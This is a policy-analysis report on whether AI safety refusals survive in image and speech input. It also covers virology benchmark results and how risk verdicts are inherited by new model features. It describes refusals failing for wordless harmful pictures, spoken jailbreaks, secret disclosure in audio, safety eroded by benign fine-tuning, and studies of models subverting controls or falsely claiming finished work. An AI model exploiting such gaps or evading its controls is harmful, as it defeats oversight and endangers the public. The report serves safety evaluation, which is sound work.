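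## Research on whether safety and capability carry over between modalities

OpenAI has published few direct comparisons of how a model handles the same request in different modalities, but outside researchers have compared many more models this way. They mostly find that refusals carry over when the harmful request is in words, whether typed, spoken or printed in a picture. Refusals are much less reliable when a picture or a sound conveys the harm without words.

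There is less evidence on whether a new modality makes a model more dangerous, and the best of it concerns virology.

### Harmful pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested 10 open models that accept pictures on 472 harmful requests. In some tests, the user typed the request. In others, the user asked a neutral question about the activity in a picture, so only the picture was harmful. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

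| Where the harm was | Average refusal rate | Lowest of 10 models | Highest of 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request, no picture | 92.6% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| Typed request and a harmful picture | 90.9% | 67.8% | 99.5% |
| Harmful words shown in a picture | 87.5% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Harmful picture without the words | 65.3% | 10.4% | 93.4% |

On a simple average of the 10 models' rates, adding a harmful picture to a typed request made little difference to how often the models refused, though individual models moved in both directions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the typed requests alone and 76.9% with a harmful picture, while Qwen3-VL-2B went from 85.6% to 95.6%. The models also refused most requests whose harmful words appeared in a picture, because they can read text in images. When the picture conveyed the harm by itself, they answered about a third of the time on average.

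That last gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose requests that models consistently refuse in text, which raises the text score. In addition, GPT-4o graded only whether a model refused, and an answer to a neutral question about a disturbing picture may contain nothing dangerous.

To explain the gap, Li and colleagues looked for the neurons (single values inside the network) that cause a refusal. They set each candidate to its average value for harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse. For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, or about one in 10,000. For pictures, they found at most nine per model, and none in two of the models.

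Switching off the text neurons cut refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and cut refusals by 20 points when only the picture was harmful. Switching off the picture neurons had no consistent effect. These models therefore seem to refuse harmful pictures largely through a mechanism they learned for text, which works well when the picture contains words and less well when it doesn't.

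The pattern appeared both when developers had added vision to a finished language model and when they had built a model for several modalities from the start. Training on text and images together, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V, therefore does not guarantee that refusals will cover both equally well.

An earlier test, *Text2VLM* (2025), moved the key words of harmful requests into pictures, much as OpenAI had done for GPT-4V. Every model refused less often. The models also understood the requests less well, but they refused less often even when they did understand them.

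### Blank pictures

Adding an image can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless questions that sound harmful. The image added no information, so if a model's responses were based only on the request, they should have been the same as without the image.

| Model | Refused without a picture | Refused with a blank picture |
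|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

These 100 questions covered only deception and harassment. The researchers repeated the test with 300 questions from 10 categories and concluded that the first test had understated the problem. Three of the four models hardly changed on plainly neutral instructions.

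The blank image also reduced harmful answers to dangerous requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. The models may have learned that people attach images more often in risky conversations. But the effect also varied with the image's color and size, which is hard to justify as caution. Telling the models to ignore the image removed only a small part of the effect.

A developer that measures only unsafe answers would see an improvement when users attach pictures, but would not see that the model had become less helpful to those users. This effect could account for part of GPT-4V's high refusal rates.

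### Spoken requests

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison for speech. It tested eight models or variants, including GPT-4o-Audio and two Gemini 3 models, in English and Chinese. It presented the same requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds.

Refusals of openly harmful requests carried over with little loss, which agrees with OpenAI's result for GPT-4o. Without jailbreaks, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of clean recordings, compared with 82.5% of English text requests.

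Other kinds of safe behavior carried over less well. Wang and colleagues asked the models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords for software services. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of text cases, 77.7% of clean recordings and 81.2% of varied recordings. The open models disclosed secrets in most cases in both text and speech, so they had little protection to lose. A developer that tests only whether a model still refuses harmful requests in speech could miss a failure like Gemini's.

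In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied why refusals carry over to spoken requests. They used five open models that each attach a speech component to an existing language model, having dropped a sixth because it refused almost nothing. The five models refused between 60% and 100% of harmful spoken requests, in a run that seems to have used about 60 requests.

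Their main experiment used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, all read aloud by a synthetic voice. It had four steps:

1. Record the network's internal state for harmful and harmless requests.
2. Calculate the average difference between the two, which gives a direction in that internal state.
3. Remove this direction at one point in the network.
4. Measure how much the model's tendency to begin with a refusal changes.

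The measure in the last step is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusing first word, such as "Sorry", to that of a complying one, such as "Sure". For Qwen2.5-Omni, it averaged 6.85 on requests from categories the researchers had held back, a ratio of roughly 940 to 1. Removing the direction in the middle of the language model lowered it to −0.25, making refusal slightly less likely than compliance. Removing the corresponding direction where the speech component joins the language model changed it by 0.013.

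A direction calculated from text alone produced 99% of the effect on spoken requests. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken refusals depend on what the language model learned from text. The size of the effect is less certain because many of the harmless requests followed templates, and the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 with more natural ones. Every recording was also a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the model may in effect have transcribed it first.

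Plain requests are an easy test, however. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them in Foo and Lee's experiment, but it refused only 51.1% of the spoken jailbreaks in *AHELM* (2025), a broad comparison of audio models. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% of the jailbreaks, and GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4%. A system that transcribed the speech and passed it to the text version of GPT-4o refused 98.9%, which suggests that GPT-4o lost little safety by processing sound directly. But the jailbreaks came from earlier research on GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness they exploited. The test had no text version for comparison with the other models, so their low scores can't show that speech weakened them.

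*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found smaller differences between audio and text. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to audio prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text prompts.

### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Wang and colleagues also created requests that are harmless as text but need a different answer because of who is speaking or what is happening nearby. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. Before each request, the researchers reminded the model that the speaker and background sounds might matter.

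| Situation | Text model told about it in writing | Gemini 3 Pro, from audio | GPT-4o-Audio, from audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 92.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 100% | 76.1% | 2.7% |
| A child is audible in the background | 99.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of answers in which the model recognized the problem and warned the user or declined. The text column gives the best result among three language models, so it shows what a strong model can do with the information, not what these two models would do. In the same study, leading audio models usually identified the child or the slurred speech correctly when asked directly, but they didn't act on it in their answers.

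Neither reading old text tests aloud, as OpenAI did, nor filtering transcripts can reveal this problem.

### Does training on a new modality weaken old refusals?

Adding a modality can change how a model handles plain text. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tracked Llama 2 Chat 7B while researchers trained it to accept images. Harmful text requests succeeded more often as training went on, even though the training data was safe. On tests that combined text and images, 96.2% of attacks succeeded. The model's other abilities hardly changed, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the loss of safety.

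*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in audio models. Researchers trained three models further on selected harmless recordings, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from less than 10% to as much as 87.12%. The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refused the harmful ones. The 87.12% figure is a worst case from carefully selected data. Because these models could already process audio, the experiment is closer to customizing a voice model than to creating one.

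This damage is avoidable. One of the models Foo and Lee tested, DeSTA2.5, gives an unchanged language model a transcript and information about the sound. Adding audio this way couldn't have weakened the language model's text refusals, and DeSTA2.5 refused 87% of the spoken harmful requests. Developers that retrain the language model can add safety training afterwards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. The research is a good reason to repeat the old text tests after adding a modality, which takes little work because the prompts already exist.

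### From open models to products

Most of the internal evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which researchers ran without filters. Commercial models are usually larger, and their developers can afford more safety training for pictures and speech. Studies that include commercial models suggest that larger models and more spending don't close every gap, since Gemini 3 Pro disclosed secrets in speech and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted to blank pictures.

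Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a hosting company's software could cause the blank-picture effect. They ran Gemma 3, an open model, on their own computers and through a commercial host. The blank picture raised the rate of needless refusals by seven percentage points in both cases, so the effect in Gemma 3 came from the network itself.

Text filters like those OpenAI ran on words from pictures and on speech transcripts should catch many of the requests that a model misses only because of their form. They can't help with wordless pictures, the weakest case Li and colleagues found. A filter that examines pictures directly could help, but developers have to test its accuracy separately.

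With the production filters off, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through its existing tests of forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI didn't compare these requests with equivalent text-only ones, so the results don't show how much safety Astra loses when a user attaches a picture.

A safeguard that carries over fully to a new modality still has its original weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a safeguard test run after the model's limited release. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. If Sol's refusals carried over perfectly to speech, about a third of such requests would still get through.

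### Virology questions that need pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio designed it to cover methods that could be misused but left out openly hazardous material. Many questions include a picture, and a text-only model can't attempt those.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that 172 of the 279 questions (62%) in one version of the test need images. It reports results only for the other 107 and warns readers not to treat those results as a score on the full test. SecureBio counted 322 questions in the version it used for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

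| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on questions in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release version | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | 57.8% |

The expert, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scores come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later GPT-5.5, outperformed all of them. SecureBio tested the last three models in the table with OpenAI's biology filters off. Astra's score, which excludes questions it refused, was the highest SecureBio had seen by September 2026. Astra scored almost the same, 57.7%, on a second version of the test.

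*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Its lead was also about two to one on the full test, which also includes questions with pictures. By early 2025, pictures no longer kept the best models below expert level.

OpenAI has its own multimodal test of virology troubleshooting, on which GPT-5.2-Codex set a record in December 2025. OpenAI also uses TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions based on 52 written laboratory procedures that aren't available online. Astra scored 48.4%, compared with 36.4% for the expert at the 80th percentile. Leading models are therefore strong at laboratory troubleshooting with or without pictures.

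These results are directly relevant to the GPT-4V footnote in which OpenAI dismissed the effect of image input on weapons risks. With image input, a current model can answer a large group of practical questions that it otherwise couldn't, and it answers them better than specialists. This doesn't measure the added danger, because a user without image input could describe the picture in words. Testers could measure that danger by giving a model each question twice, once with the image and once with a novice's description of it. If the novice left out an important detail, the difference between the model's two scores would be the uplift from image input.

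The VCT covers image input only, so a score on it can't replace a test of an image generator.

### Persuasion by text, voice and video

There is little evidence that a new modality makes a model more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than prepared and paid human experts. The conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes, were all in writing, so the study can't show whether a voice would have made the models more persuasive. Its discussion cites large studies of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

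Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for feminism, argued against it, or stayed neutral. Both kinds of argument moved opinions in the intended direction, and the feminist one moved them further. The study had no written version of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the model is more or less persuasive in speech than in text.

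One experiment, in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), tested persuasion in both writing and speech. A language model persuaded people more than a control conversation did in two written groups, of 32 and 106 people, and in an audio group of 24. The audio group is too small to reveal a moderate difference between speech and writing. Its members also saw a transcript as they talked, so they got the arguments in both forms.

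OpenAI's 2024 voice study of GPT-4o also lacked a direct comparison with text. Together, these studies give no reason to expect speech or video to have a large general advantage over text. But they measure how well arguments change opinions, whereas a scam that uses a clone of a relative's voice to ask for money depends on the listener believing the voice is real.

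## Whether a parent model's verdict on catastrophic risk should carry over

When a developer applies a released model's verdict to a new feature, it relies on an argument that it seldom writes out in full:

1. The developer tested the parent model properly.
2. The new feature adds no ability that matters for the risk.
3. The safeguards work on the new kind of input or output.
4. Nothing else relevant has changed since the tests.

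If all four premises are true, the verdict carries over. Disagreements about short addenda are mostly over how often the premises hold and how much evidence the developer should have to show.

### The premises against the record

The first premise was in doubt for o1, OpenAI's December 2024 reasoning model. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the card mostly reported tests of an earlier version, and that the scores on dangerous capabilities were too low to be credible even for that version. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight safety reports from four companies, rates the same card highly for its caution. OpenAI warned in the card that the tested model was near-final and that the results were a lower bound on the risk. Both judgments can be right. The warning helps people who read the o1 card, but an addendum that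 repeats only the risk rating omits it.

Careful outside testing can also leave a lot of uncertainty that a one-word rating can't show. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually good access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version. Its measurement of the model's ability on software tasks still depended heavily on how it treated certain runs.

The Pro versions of OpenAI's models are a hard case for the second premise. They appear to use the same networks as the standard versions but run several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post by two outside researchers, objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for biological research. The researchers had noticed the gap by accident, after they spent $6,000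 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version and got a surprisingly good result. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters still applied.

Extra computation can make a system seem much more capable. If a model solves a hard laboratory problem in 20% of independent attempts, it will find the right answer at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A system that could reliably pick out that answer would therefore look far more capable than the model alone.

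A commenter on the post made the good point that attackers could build something similar around the standard model themselves, so the tests of that model should already allow for it. OpenAI's framework supports this, since it calls for tests with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model work through a task). If OpenAI follows that rule, the parent's verdict covers Pro, but OpenAI should then also have results for something close to Pro and could publish them.

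OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 card takes a more selective approach. It generally treats that model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, but reports separate tests of Pro where the Pro setting could materially change the risk. OpenAI had done something similar for GPT-5 in biology, because that model was near the High threshold.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows that the third premise can hold for some safeguards but not others. OpenAI had to adapt its biological policy and monitor to images, but it could reuse its slower review of conversations and accounts, because suspending an account works just as well whether the user was asking for text or images.

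The fourth premise is easy to overlook because a model can change while its name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI distinguished the versions by month. If a later document carried over a verdict on "GPT-5.6 Sol" without giving the month, it could refer to either version.

A verdict on catastrophic risk can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A result from January may therefore understate what the same model can do in December.

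### Capability verdicts and safeguard claims

"Below High" is a verdict about capability. It means the model couldn't give enough dangerous help to cross the threshold, even to someone who got past every refusal. A claim that safeguards work is instead about how many people will get past them.

New features affect the two differently. Speech may weaken refusals without adding knowledge, while a web browser may add information without weakening refusals.

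The second premise therefore matters most for capability verdicts, and the third matters most for safeguards. If a model is rated well below High in biology, its release doesn't depend on biological safeguards, so it matters little if the third premise fails. If the model is rated High, its release does depend on them, so a feature that gets around them is a serious problem even if the rating is still correct.

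According to Samadi, Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model separates the claim that the model's chemical and biological abilities were probably high-risk before safeguards from the claim that the remaining risk was acceptable after them. Anyone writing an addendum to that report would therefore know which claim a new feature put in question.

OpenAI makes the same separation internally. Its Safeguards Report must cover how severe harm could happen, how well each protection works, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. Samadi points out that OpenAI doesn't generally publish these reports in full, so outsiders see the rating more clearly than the case for the safeguards.

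SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The model therefore showed little sign of excessive caution, and there was considerable room for stricter refusals. A product built on Sol could inherit its High rating without much worry, but it would be a mistake to treat the adequacy of Sol's safeguards as equally settled.

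### The cost of being wrong

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, applying stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. If such a precaution proves unnecessary, the company has paid for extra monitoring and refused some biology students' harmless questions, but if a "below High" verdict is wrong, it has released a dangerous model without the safeguards its own policy requires.

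This difference affects how much evidence a developer needs. Let *p* be the chance that a feature takes a model over the threshold, *q* the chance that a new test would detect this, *L* the expected loss from releasing such a model without strong safeguards, and *C* the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a release of this kind has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, so that *L* is $1 billion. The test costs $200,000 and detects the problem half the time. If the feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the model over the threshold, the test prevents an expected loss of $500,000 and is worth running. At 1 in 100,000, it prevents an expected loss of only $5,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely. But whether the test is worth running depends partly on how close the parent was to the threshold, which a bare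 "below High" doesn't reveal.

A new test is less useful for a product that inherits both a High rating and the matching safeguards, as dots did in biology, because the result is unlikely to change what the company does.

Carrying over a High rating isn't always safe, though. A new feature could take a model from High to Critical, and a cautious rating doesn't strengthen weak safeguards. A new version can also be the first in its model family to reach High. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. If OpenAI had kept its verdict on the previous Instant model, it would have released this one without the safeguards it judged necessary.

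### The case for short addenda

Most new features run on a network that the developer has already examined at length. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. For GPT-5.5, it also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Repeating all of this because a model can now speak would mostly measure the same abilities again. It would also leave the qualified outside teams, which are small, less time to test the next new model.

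A short addendum also lets a developer concentrate on what the feature changes. The first Codex addendum, for example, included a new test for false claims of finished work. A developer that had to rerun its full set of biology tests first might have spent less effort looking for that problem.

A five-page document on launch day, with honest references to earlier tests, would have helped GPT-4o's first users more than the full card published almost three months later. A long card that mostly repeats an earlier one also makes readers search for the few new paragraphs.

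### Objections and replies

Critics of carrying over the parent model's verdict worry that search, speech, image output and a coding agent might each be harmless alone, while a product with all four could help a novice from the first question to the finished experiment. Defenders reply that nobody can test every combination, since six optional features can be turned on or off in 64 ways. Even full retesting after every launch would miss a dangerous combination unless the developer chose the right one to test. It makes more sense to test the most capable combination that customers can use, and to retest when a new feature makes it stronger.

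A second worry is that the evidence behind the parent model's verdict goes out of date. Better prompts and tools can get more out of an old model, and a benchmark that once separated strong models from weak ones may no longer do so. Defenders of short addenda can answer that evidence ages whether or not a feature is added, so an expiry date is a better remedy than a retest at every launch. The EU code's six-month updates for the most capable models work roughly this way. The worry still applies to addenda whose inherited verdicts have no expiry date.

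Chains of references create another problem, because a model's safeguards and its baseline can come from different predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) builds its cybersecurity protections on those of GPT-5.3-Codex, but uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline for comparing results, because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. Chains can also hide gradual change. If each of five versions scores three percentage points higher than the last, every step looks minor, but the fifth is 15 points above the original. A developer can fix this with little extra work by comparing each new version with the last model that went through full testing, even if that model isn't the immediate parent. This seems to solve the problem of gradual change, provided that developers publish the comparison.

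The hardest objection to answer is that the developer decides whether its own product needs a test. It has a launch date to meet, and testing can only delay the launch. The usual reply is that nobody else knows the model well enough to judge, and that a company that hides a dangerous ability risks its reputation and, increasingly, legal penalties. Those risks may be enough to deter deliberate concealment, but they do less to prevent wishful thinking, which leaves no record unless the company has to write down its reasons.

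Together, the replies support a short addendum if the developer has tested a strong combination, set an expiry date, compared the system with the last fully tested model, and published its reasons, but not a footnote that meets none of these conditions.

### Medical devices and safety cases

Regulators of other products have dealt with inherited safety claims for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell many medical devices by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

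A manufacturer that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if there is a major change in the intended use. The manufacturer makes that judgment first, much as OpenAI does under its framework. But if it decides against a new application, it is expected to keep a written justification, which government inspectors can ask to see.

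The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, shows how the system can fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2005 as substantially equivalent to earlier implants, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted ASR devices in roughly 93,000 people worldwide. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, three researchers later traced the implant's ancestry through 95 earlier devices, including designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often.

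Each comparison in that chain may have looked reasonable, but nobody had tested the combination of cup, head and stem in patients before it went on sale. The analogy with AI is limited, because an implant with a new shape is a new physical object, whereas a voice feature may use the same network as the text version. AI developers are worse off in another respect, because repeat operations recorded in the registry revealed the hip's failure, but a society can't learn about help with biological weapons by waiting for cases to accumulate.

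Safety-case practice, common in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries, relies more on argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. When engineers change the system, they find the claims that depended on the old design and argue those again, but can keep the rest. Under British offshore rules, an operator planning a material change must get the regulator to accept a revised case before going ahead.

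A good addendum would do something close to this, which doesn't require repeating every test. Samadi observes that AI companies' reports already work as safety cases in practice, though the companies rarely call them that. The reports usually don't explicitly link each claim to the facts it depends on, so a reader can't tell which claims a new feature affects.

Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. An AI developer could likewise publish, with the parent model's card, a list of planned features and the tests each would require. It would then choose the tests before it was under pressure to meet a feature's launch date.

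### What evaluators and critics have proposed

Most recent proposals are about outside access to AI companies, and few deal with addenda directly. METR has moved away from judging each release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, using their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals regardless of launches, and a second round covered August to October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how developers could analyze internal incidents, controls on their own agents, and how AI affects the speed of their research.

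Periodic assessment would work well for evidence that goes out of date and for gradual change across many small releases. It would help less with image and speech features, because METR focuses on loss of control, while a dangerous diagram is a misuse problem.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before a public release is too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using a model internally. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

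OpenAI began a limited version of this in November 2026, announced in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

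Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but wrote that the pilot didn't meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Many researchers told reporters the same, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Neither Apollo's project nor Transluce's covers whether a new feature needs a new test. That question would be a natural next assignment because it addresses the objection developers have the most trouble answering. An embedded assessor could read a sample of decisions not to test and publish how many had a written reason and how many of those reasons were good. Apollo also secured the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, and that right would be just as useful here.

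The two researchers who wrote about GPT-5.4 Pro suggested a faster approach, in which a team of one to three people would keep a set of existing tests ready and run them on any major release that lacked a substantive card. They expected cost to be the main obstacle. The team would usually have to test the public product with its filters on, so a low score might reflect either weak abilities or good safeguards. The tests would still reveal an unexpectedly strong product, as the researchers' own $6,000 mistake did.

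Samadi's proposal, which applies most directly to the documents, is that a reader should be able to trace each claim from the exact version tested, through the method and threshold, to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the person or group that approved the release. Samadi finds that reporting is weakest on what happens after release, because companies rarely publish monitoring results or records of changes.

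### A minimum for inherited claims

With the addition of what has changed since the parent's tests, Samadi's chain can serve as a minimum standard for addenda. For each claim that it takes over, a developer would need to state:

1. **Source.** The exact version of the model that it tested, the date, and the document with the results.
2. **Kind of claim.** Whether the claim is about capability or about safeguards.
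3. **Margin.** The score and the threshold, or at least whether the model was near the threshold or far below it.
4. **Conditions.** The tools and settings in the test, the kinds of input and output, and whether refusals and filters were on.
5. **Changes.** Every relevant difference between the tested system and the new product.
6. **Reason.** Why those differences don't matter for this risk, with any measurement that supports the answer.
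7. **Limits.** What nobody has tested, and which future change or date would end the claim.
8. **Decision.** Who approved the inheritance, and whether anyone outside the company reviewed it.

A broad band such as "less than half the threshold" would be enough for sensitive tests, where a developer might object that exact scores would help attackers choose a model. An outside evaluator could confirm the band.

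An entry for a text model that gains speech could read as follows, with invented figures:

> The new product inherits its biology capability verdict, below High, from the May 3 version of Model A. The company tested Model A in April with refusals off, web search on, and typed questions and answers. It scored 31% on laboratory troubleshooting, where 50% is the warning level; the Model A card has the full results. The new product only adds speech. The company expects no effect on the verdict, because the same network produces the answers and it scored 30% when testers read the questions aloud. Nobody has tested spoken help during live laboratory work. The verdict expires on November 3, or earlier if the company adds live video or retrains the model. The company's safety group approved this decision without outside review.

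That is a little over 100 words. Entries for all three of OpenAI's tracked categories would fit on one page.
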